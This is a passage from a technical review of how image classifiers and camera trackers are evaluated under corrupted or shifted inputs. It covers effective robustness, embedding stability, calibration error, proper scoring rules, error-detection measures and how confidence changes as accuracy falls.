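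An ordinary model has a $\rho$ near zero. If the trend predicted 68% for the first model above and 79% for the second (figures invented for illustration), the first would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −3.

The trend is a straight line only after the logit function, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, is applied to both accuracies. This function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% is as large as one from 50% to 67%. The baseline at each level of clean accuracy comes from models at that level, so it already accounts for how much accuracy they normally lose, which avoids one weakness of relative mCE.

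Taori and colleagues found that most methods meant to make models robust gave them little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but only slightly. In the best case they cite, the loss of accuracy shrank from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

In the same data, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. This is good evidence that a low mCE does not show robustness in general. It is weaker evidence about robustness to real fog or sensor noise, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not degraded.

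A model can also have a positive $\rho$ and be less accurate on shifted data than a model without the robustness training. On video frames, where each model was scored on its worst answer within a group of near-identical frames, models trained against attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. Their effective robustness was positive because their clean accuracy was so low that the trend predicted even lower accuracy on the frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for an improvement in accuracy on the shifted data itself.

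### Measuring the embedding

A foundation model has no fixed list of classes, so researchers may want to know how stable its embeddings are before anyone builds a classifier on them. To measure this, Liu and colleagues scale every embedding $f(x)$ to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere with radius 1. $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ after an edit of strength $k$, and $\mathbb{K}$ is the range of strengths, including no edit at all. Their first measure uses the largest angle between any two of the resulting embeddings:

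$$\mathcal{R}_{cs} = \frac{1 - \min_{k_1,k_2 \in \mathbb{K}} \cos\big(f(P(x,k_1)),\, f(P(x,k_2))\big)}{2}$$

The second, $\mathcal{R}_{ed}$, is half the largest straight-line distance between any two embeddings. It always equals $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}_{cs}}$, so it adds no information. The third, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. For all three, 0 means the edits have no effect, and larger values mean less robustness.

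Liu and colleagues set out five properties that such a measure should have:

- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It never falls when the range of edits grows.
- It is 0 if all the embeddings coincide.
- It is 1 if some set of the embeddings sums to zero, which they treat as the worst case.
- It stays the same if the whole embedding space rotates.

DivergenceRadius has all five, but the other two measures lack the fourth. For example, three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle sum to zero, and the smallest ball around them has radius 1. But the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so $\mathcal{R}_{cs}$ is only 0.75, and $\mathcal{R}_{ed}$ is about 0.87.

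The choice between DivergenceRadius and $\mathcal{R}_{ed}$ matters little in practice. By a standard theorem of geometry, DivergenceRadius is always between 1 and about 1.41 times $\mathcal{R}_{ed}$, and the ratio was not close to 1.41 for any of the tested edits. DivergenceRadius takes more work to compute, and Liu and colleagues approximated it from five evenly spaced strengths of each edit.

One study tested four CLIP models and two DINO v2 models under nine edits, including JPEG compression, blur, frost and noise. Vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size under every edit. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINO v2 model was more stable than the smaller one. Neither family was more stable under every edit. For models of the same architecture and size, JPEG compression gave a radius of 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for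 CLIP, while defocus blur gave 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

The same edits also reduced classification accuracy. CLIP, used as a classifier without further training, correctly classified 68.4% of clean ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell by 9.4 points under frosted glass blur, 8.3 under defocus blur and 1.1 under changes in contrast. A classifier trained on the embeddings of the larger DINO v2 model started at 86.6% and lost 3.7, 4.4 and 0.2 points under the same edits. Liu and colleagues found that edits that moved the embeddings further on average also tended to cause larger average losses in accuracy, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 for each classifier on ImageNet and on a set of food photographs.

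These correlations are high, but each is computed from nine points, one per edit, for a single model. They show that the measures can identify which edits will harm a given model, but not that a model with a smaller radius will lose less accuracy than another model. A small movement on the sphere may change one network's answer if its classes are close together there, while a larger movement may leave another network's answer unchanged.

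A small radius does not show that a model is accurate. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained CLIP only to keep the embeddings of original and compressed images similar. The radius fell to 0.01, which indicates almost perfect robustness, but accuracy fell to 0.16%. When they also rewarded the model for staying close to its original embeddings, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was nearly 68%.

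### Corruptions that models have already seen

ImageNet-C was designed to test models on corruptions that were absent from their training data, but the training data of web-trained models probably includes them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A model trained on such pictures may score well because its training data included blur, without being any better at handling new corruptions.

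The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third lightens and darkens alternate squares. The others add geometric shapes, break the image into bent vertical lines, or shift strips of it sideways as in a faulty video signal. Each distortion is applied at five intensities, and models must sort the images into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

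Li and colleagues offer two kinds of numerical evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. First, they used a standard measure of distance between image collections, which compares the averages and spreads of their embeddings. The distance from the web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Second, the models' scores levelled off at a high value on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but were lower and varied widely on LAION-C. The second result is weaker evidence, since a familiar corruption is also difficult if it is strong enough.

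The distortions leave enough of the picture to recognise. When the researchers trained a large vision transformer on them, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. They also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and shifted strips, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. Some of these models therefore cope well with distortions that probably weren't in their training data, so familiarity can't entirely explain good performance on ImageNet-era corruptions.

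Prior exposure to the corruptions in ImageNet-C has removed much of its value as a test of how models handle the unexpected. It is still useful for choosing a model for blurry photographs, where it doesn't matter if the model learned about blur in training. LAION-C would be a poor guide for that choice because it uses distortions such as mosaics, which ordinary cameras don't produce.

### Synthetic corruptions and real conditions

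Software generates ImageNet-C's fog and noise, and many studies never compare such simulated corruptions with real ones. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests how well a system detects drones in video with simulated fog, and leaves real fog to future work. A useful simulation should lead to the same choice between two models as real fog would, even if the error rates differ.

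In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested this for camera tracking, in which software reconstructs a camera's path from its video. They compared two neural trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, with ORB-SLAM2, an older system that follows distinctive points from frame to frame. They ran all three on 115 corrupted versions of one drive from the KITTI driving dataset. Some versions used simple image edits like those in ImageNet-C, some used effects that account for the depth or physics of the scene, and others combined two effects. The main score was the typical distance in metres between the estimated and true paths after aligning them.

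The ranking of the two neural trackers depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons with simple edits, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons with the more physical effects and in 14 of 15 with the combined ones. The combined effects were then compared with real recordings from another dataset, 4Seasons.

| Synthetic condition | Better tracker, synthetic | Real condition | Better tracker, real |
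|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with altered contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog with altered contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness with altered contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

The tracker that did better in simulated rain also did better in real rain, and the same was true for fog. However, the tracker that did better under the simulated lighting change did worse in the real evening. Thomas and colleagues point out that a uniform change of brightness and contrast omits much of what happens in the evening, including sensor noise, automatic exposure and headlights.

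However, two matches out of three are weak support for the imitations, because all three imitations favoured DROID-SLAM and always choosing DROID-SLAM would have done equally well. Adding physical detail didn't fix the lighting mismatch either, since DROID-SLAM also won under the depth-aware simulation of low light. The simplest edits, which changed only brightness or contrast, favoured DPVO at every severity tested, matching the result from the real evening.

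The route may matter as much as the weather, so the reversal in the evening could have a cause other than the light. The real recordings came from different streets and a different camera, and even on clean KITTI videos, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another. Each corrupted condition also had only one run.

The study gives firmer evidence of two scoring problems. First, a higher severity level did not always make the task harder, since DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres in the lightest simulated rain to 87.9 metres in the heaviest. Second, an average error can hide complete failures. ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path in 26 of 63 attempts with simple edits, so averaging only the remaining runs would make it look more robust than it is. The two neural trackers always returned a path, but under the more physical and combined effects it was often more than 100 metres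 off. Thomas and colleagues therefore report how often each system produces a usable path before they report how accurate those paths are.

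## How is the reliability of confidence measured?

To measure calibration, Guo and colleagues sort a model's predictions by confidence into $M$ equal-width bins between 0 and 1. For each bin $B_m$, they compute the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, which is the share of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap from the diagonal may come from only a handful of images.

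### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights the gap in each bin by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 images. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%, so the gap is 0.10. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A related measure, maximum calibration error, is the largest gap, here 0.10. It is useful when the worst case matters, but it depends on a single bin.

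ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had got 26 of the 40 images right instead of 22, it would have been underconfident on them by 5 points, and the ECE would still be 0.08. The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy, and a positive value means overconfidence. It is 0.78 − 0.70 = +0.08 in the first case and 0.78 − 0.74 = +0.04 in the second. However, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another and leave a signed gap of zero. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore report both measures for 16 image models that they tested on satellite and aerial pictures.

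Some papers use "overconfidence" for a different quantity. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, define it as the average confidence on wrong answers, $o$. Their underconfidence, $u$, is the average of 1 minus the confidence on right answers. The signed gap combines the two:

$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o\,(1-\text{accuracy}) - u\cdot\text{accuracy}$$

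A model that is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.7 has $o = 0.7$ and $u = 0.3$. The two terms cancel, so the model is perfectly calibrated despite an overconfidence of 0.7. A model can also reduce $o$ by lowering its confidence on every image. A low $o$ is therefore not enough to show good calibration.

### Bins and small test sets

The choice of bins affects the ECE. Suppose that, with ten equal-width bins, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 50 predictions at 0.82, with 46 right, and 50 at 0.88, with 39 right. Both groups are off by 10 points, but in opposite directions, so the bin's average confidence of 0.85 matches its accuracy of 85% and the bin adds nothing to the ECE. With 15 equal-width bins, the two groups would fall into different bins and both gaps would count.

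Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, so the share of right answers in a bin tends to differ more from its true value by chance. ECE counts every such deviation as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence on 10 images, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. With 1,000 images, the average difference is about 1 point.

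*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured the combined effect using simulated predictions whose true calibration error was known. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to find the best number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images.

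Two alternatives reduce or avoid the dependence on bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins at high confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted classifier. For absolute gaps, its estimate is unbiased as long as the classifier correctly identifies where the confidence is too high and where it is too low, even if its estimates of the size of the gaps are wrong.

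Fixed bins remain common, and Lehmann and colleagues use 15 of equal width. Three of their four classification test sets have about 1,000 images. If those images were spread evenly, each bin would hold about 67, and at 50% confidence chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points between confidence and accuracy. This effect is smaller on clean images if most predictions fall in the top few bins, but it can grow on corrupted images as the confidences spread out. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between two models on 1,000 shifted images is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated. Repeatedly resampling the test images shows how much the ECE varies by chance, but it does not reveal the bias.

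### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

ECE is zero for any model that always states its overall accuracy, whatever the image shows. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoid this by comparing each prediction with its own outcome, without bins. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for image $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Over $N$ images and $K$ classes,

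$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_{i,\text{true}}$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If a model gives 80% to cat, 15% to dog and 5% to fox and the picture shows a cat, the Brier score is 0.065 and the NLL is 0.22. If the picture shows a dog, they are 1.365 and 1.90.

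The Brier score of one image can't exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit. An image whose true class is given a probability of one in a million has an NLL of 13.8, so a few extreme errors can dominate the average. Ovadia and colleagues list this as a drawback of NLL, and they criticize the Brier score for being insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. They also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes their ImageNet figures 1,000 times smaller than those from the formula above. Brier scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

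NLL can worsen while accuracy improves. Late in the training of Guo and colleagues' overconfident 110-layer network, the NLL on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Both scores are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities that she believes. It is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. (In their convention higher scores are better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work reverses this.) A simple case shows why squared error is proper. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected squared error is

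$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the score is lowest exactly when $p = q$. Absolute error lacks this property. At $q = 0.7$, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 for a confidence of 1, so a model can improve its expected score by being overconfident.

The Brier score also splits into three parts. The split is easiest to see if the score covers only the stated confidence, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $a$ be the overall accuracy, and let group $m$ contain the share $w_m$ of predictions, all with confidence $c_m$ and with accuracy $a_m$. Then

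$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (a_m-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (c_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall average, as *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) explains. Resolution is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, which improves the score. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. For the 100 images above, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability is 0.210 − 0.015 + 0.007 = 0.202. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to proper scores in general and suggests that it accounts for much of the Brier score's popularity.

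A model that gives every prediction the same confidence has no resolution, so its proper score can be no better than the uncertainty term. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, uses the Brier score and log loss (another name for NLL) as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

### Measures of error detection

If a system accepts only predictions whose confidence is above some threshold, lowering the threshold makes it accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every threshold. The area under the curve is the AUROC, the ranking measure introduced earlier, which counts a right and a wrong answer with equal confidence as half a success. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 accepts 48 of the 70 right answers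 and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, and the AUROC is 64%.

The risk-coverage curve is closer to what an operator needs to know. Coverage is the share of images that the system answers, starting with those it is most confident about, and risk is the error rate on those images. At 60% coverage, the example model gets 12 of 60 images wrong, a risk of 20%. At full coverage, its risk is 30%.

The table compares this model with a recalibrated copy, whose confidence values are 0.8 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, and with a model whose confidence is always 0.7.

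| Measure | Original | Recalibrated | Always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Signed gap | +0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.202 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| AUROC, right against wrong | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| Error rate at 60% coverage | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The constant model has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the original, but its confidence can't identify its errors, so choosing 60% of its answers by confidence is the same as choosing them at random. Recalibration reduces the original model's ECE to zero without changing how well its confidence detects errors.

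Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both how many errors a model makes and how well its confidence identifies them. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, describes a flaw in AURC. At low coverage the risk is an average over very few images, so one very confident error can raise it sharply. In one CIFAR-10 example from the paper, the method with lower accuracy and worse confidence ranking got the better AURC. A few confident errors out of 446 caused this result, and their images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

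Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all images instead of by the accepted ones. It is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all levels of coverage, and it follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The original model in the table scores 0.12, and the constant model scores 0.15. The choice of measure also matters in practice. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

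### How falling accuracy affects the scores

Corruption lowers accuracy, and all of these measures depend on accuracy. For ECE and the signed gap, part of this dependence is arithmetic. Average confidence can't exceed 1, so a model that is right on 95% of clean images can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 40%, the limit rises to 60 points. Suppose fog leaves two models' average confidence unchanged at 0.9 but lowers the accuracy of one to 80% and that of the other to 60%. Their signed gaps are then 0.10 and 0.30, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. A more robust model can therefore look better calibrated on shifted images merely because it is right more often.

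ECE can also be low when confidence is useless. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret below 50% accuracy, because a model that is usually wrong, and more confident when wrong than when right, may still have a fairly low ECE. For example, a ten-class model might assign a confidence of 0.25 to its answers on 50 images and get 8 right, then assign 0.15 on another 50 and get 12 right. Its ECE is 0.09, about the same as in the first example, and its signed gap is zero, but its AUROC is 44%, which means its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones slightly less often than chance would.

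Proper scores combine accuracy and calibration more explicitly. The overconfident model for foggy images described earlier (90% right, 99% confident) has a Brier score of 0.098 for its confidence, while the calibrated one (60% for both) has 0.240. Lower is better, so the overconfident model scores much better. This is reasonable as a measure of the overall quality of the probabilities, but it doesn't show which model is better calibrated. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports the Brier score together with ECE, on clean and shifted images, because the two complement each other.

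Jaeger and colleagues point out that AUROC tests each model on its own errors, and some errors are easier to detect than others, so a model's accuracy can affect its AUROC. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right and its confidence doesn't separate the 10 errors from the rest, so its AUROC is 50%. A second model makes the same errors and also gets 10 more images wrong, all with very low confidence. Its AUROC is 75%, even though it makes twice as many errors and its confidence separates only the additional ones from the correct answers. AUGRC, for which lower is better, ranks the first model higher, at 0.05 compared with 0.06 for the second.

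Excess AURC, which subtracts the best possible AURC for a given accuracy, was meant to isolate how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It can fail when accuracy is near chance. Under simulated sensor noise, Lehmann and colleagues saw excess AURC improve beyond severity 2, where average accuracy was already 29% or less. They attribute the improvement to the collapse in accuracy, because when nearly every answer is wrong, there are few right answers for even a perfect ranking to put first.

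### What a fair comparison must report

Comparing two models on shifted images requires at least four figures for each: accuracy, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, ECE, and a measure of error detection such as AUROC or AUGRC. Accuracy matters because it limits how overconfident a model can be. The comparison also requires the same images and the same bins for both models.

These figures should be reported separately for each severity. If a model is underconfident by 5 points on clean images and overconfident by 5 points on foggy ones, pooling equal numbers of both gives a signed gap of zero and may also shrink the pooled ECE. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* avoids this cancellation by computing calibration for each held-out group of images before averaging. Calibration on clean images is also a poor substitute for calibration on shifted ones. When Lehmann and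 colleagues ranked their 16 models by ECE on clean images and again under simulated cloud of severity 3, the two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07).

Recalibration matters because models can differ in ECE merely through the scale of their logits. If one model's logits are twice as large as another's, both give the same answers, but the first has higher confidence everywhere. Temperature scaling can remove this difference with a single fitted number, and a comparison without it might credit the difference to robustness. Figures from before recalibration are also necessary, because they reflect the confidence users get when they run the model as published. Error detection needs both sets of figures too, because with more than two classes temperature scaling can change which of two images gets the higher confidence.

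The correction must be fitted on clean images only. Developers rarely have labelled examples of the fog or sensor faults that will affect a system later, so fitting the correction on shifted images would make the model look better than it would be in use. Lehmann and colleagues fit the temperature once, on 400 clean images, and keep it fixed for every corruption and severity. They also train the same kind of simple classifier on top of each pretrained model, so that a difference between two models can't come from the type of classifier.

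When two models have the same accuracy, one may have the lower ECE and the other the higher AUROC, so the better choice depends on how the confidence will be used. The model with the lower ECE is better for a system that feeds the probabilities into a further calculation, such as an expected cost. A clinic that can recheck only a fixed number of scans a day needs the most likely errors ranked first, so the model with the higher AUROC is better there.

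## What happens to confidence when the images are perturbed?

On perturbed images a model's accuracy falls, and its confidence usually falls too, but by less. The signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) shows the effect on calibration. Comparing the gap on shifted images with the gap on clean ones gives

$$\text{gap}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{gap}_{\text{clean}} + \text{accuracy lost} - \text{confidence lost}$$

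Suppose a model has an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 90% on clean photographs, and fog lowers its confidence to 80% and its accuracy to 60%. Its overconfidence grows from 1 point to 20, because accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by only 11. Overconfidence grows whenever confidence falls less than accuracy. The final gap also depends on the starting gap. A model that was underconfident by 10 points on clean images would end up overconfident by only 9 points after the same losses.

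This relation could help an operator, who can see the confidence of a system in use but rarely knows the right answers. If the gap stayed at its clean value, the operator could estimate the current accuracy by subtracting the lost confidence from the clean accuracy, an estimate that *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) writes as

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{confidence lost}$$

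In the fog example this gives 90 − 11 = 79%, far above the true 60%. Even so, *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that the drop in confidence was very informative about the drop in accuracy, for both synthetic and natural shifts. The drop in confidence can be informative even if it is always too small, as long as it is a steady fraction of the drop in accuracy.

That fraction may differ from one kind of shift to another. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating accuracy by counting the images whose confidence exceeds a learned threshold. Their estimates were two to four times more precise than those of earlier methods. They also proved that estimating accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier, so every such method relies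 on some assumption about the shift.

### Seven methods on 80 sets of corrupted images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of how reliable different methods' confidence remains under shift. For images, they trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table shows each method's expected calibration error (ECE). The median and upper quartile are calculated across the 80 versions.

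| Method | Source of the probabilities | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | Softmax of one network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | One network, with logits rescaled to suit clean images | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | Average of ten separately trained networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
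| Dropout | Average of 128 runs, each with random units switched off | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | The same, but only just before the last layer | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | Average of 128 runs, with weights drawn from learned distributions | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer variational inference | The same, but only in the last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

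Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as severity rose. The methods had similarly low ECE at low severity and differed mainly under stronger corruption. Good calibration on clean images usually did not mean good calibration on shifted ones.

Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean validation images. On perturbed CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the median expected calibration error by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%. Recalibrating on clean images therefore still helped, but it helped less where the miscalibration was more severe.

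Ensembles were clearly the best calibrated method under strong corruption. On ImageNet, their upper-quartile ECE was about a third of the unmodified network's. They were also the most accurate method on corrupted images, which may explain part of their lead in ECE. Size doesn't seem to explain it, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

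Dropout had a median ECE of 0.043 on ImageNet, compared with 0.102 for the unmodified network, but its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. Its confidence matched its accuracy better, while its probabilities as a whole were no better. (The tables evidently give the Brier score without the paper's division by the number of classes, since no ImageNet score could otherwise exceed 0.002.)

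*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports that expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rose steadily with severity for every method tested, including its own. Standard corrections fitted after training did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

The damage also varies between datasets, and it can be hard to notice. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested models for medical images and found that corruption could make their probabilities less reliable even when they still separated the classes well. On skin lesions, two models that still separated the classes well had average rises in ECE of 0.113 and 0.094, while on chest X-rays the rise never exceeded 0.038. Across 43 comparisons, loss of class separation correlated with loss of calibration at 0.63, explaining only about 40% of the variation in calibration loss.

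### Visible damage and unfamiliar subtypes

Confidence might fall on corrupted images because they look unlike the training data. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, compared corruption with a shift that leaves the images undamaged. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "big cat", from only some of the kinds within each category, then tested them on other kinds. An unfamiliar big cat still belongs in "big cat", so the correct answer is still one of the network's options.

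Confidence fell much less than accuracy. The largest test used 25 ImageNet categories, with 383 kinds in the training set and 3,872 new kinds in the test set. A ResNet-50's accuracy was 91.0% on images of familiar kinds and 60.7% on images of new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) therefore grew from 2.4 to 21.6 points. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC for error detection falling from 0.93 to 0.78.

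To compare the new kinds with corruption, Su and colleagues applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severities each, to the images of familiar kinds. Stronger corruption lowers both accuracy and confidence more, so a fair comparison needs equal losses of accuracy. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the point where accuracy had fallen as much as it did on the new kinds, then recorded the loss of confidence at that point. The table gives the averages in percentage points. Its last two columns are calculated using the gap arithmetic and are approximate.

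| Dataset | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost, corruption | Confidence lost, new kinds | Growth in gap, corruption | Growth in gap, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32.4 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 23.5 |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 38.6 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 12.6 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 8.8 |

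Averaged over the four datasets, the network's confidence fell by 17.3 points on corrupted images and by 9.9 points on images of new kinds. Corruption is therefore the more favourable case, although even then confidence fell only about 60% as far as accuracy.

The difference matters for anyone who estimates accuracy from confidence. On corrupted images of the ImageNet categories, confidence fell by 18.6 points and accuracy by 30.3. An operator who assumed the same proportion on new kinds, where confidence fell by 10.8 points, would estimate an accuracy loss of about 18 points instead of 30.

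However, this comparison covers only one network design, which Su and colleagues trained from scratch. They repeated it on the ImageNet categories with a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and most of the contrast disappeared. The pretrained network lost 0.56 points of confidence per point of accuracy under corruption and 0.52 on new kinds, compared with 0.76 and 0.37 for the network trained from scratch. Pretraining made confidence respond more to new kinds and less to corruption. Since most vision systems now start from a pretrained model, the contrast may be much weaker in practice. (The 0.76 is also higher than the 0.61 that the matched comparison implies, so Su and colleagues probably calculated the two in different ways.)

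The iNaturalist row is the weakest of the four. It rests on only three corruptions, because most of the others reduced accuracy more than the new species did, even at the lowest severity.

Confidence was more reliable on new kinds when the training data had more variety. The network had seen 117 kinds of dog, and it was right on 96.0% of images of new kinds. It had seen only three kinds of big cat, and its accuracy on big cats fell from 96.0% to 5.3% when the kinds were new, with an ECE of about 81 points. This difference may arise because dogs are more alike than big cats, but a further experiment supports the role of variety. With the number of training images held fixed, raising the number of kinds per category from one to four reduced the rise in ECE from 31 to 23 points.

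Recalibrating on familiar kinds of perturbation helped only a little, as in the 2019 comparison. In the ImageNet test, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on new kinds from 21.7 to 17.8 points.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues tested newer models, including geospatial foundation models, which are pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Eight of their 16 models were of this type, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline built from random filters. They simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur on four classification datasets. Cloud and its shadow covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and the whole image at severity 5. Motion blur smeared each image sideways over 3 to 21 pixels.

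| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 models | ECE, geospatial models | ECE, models from everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
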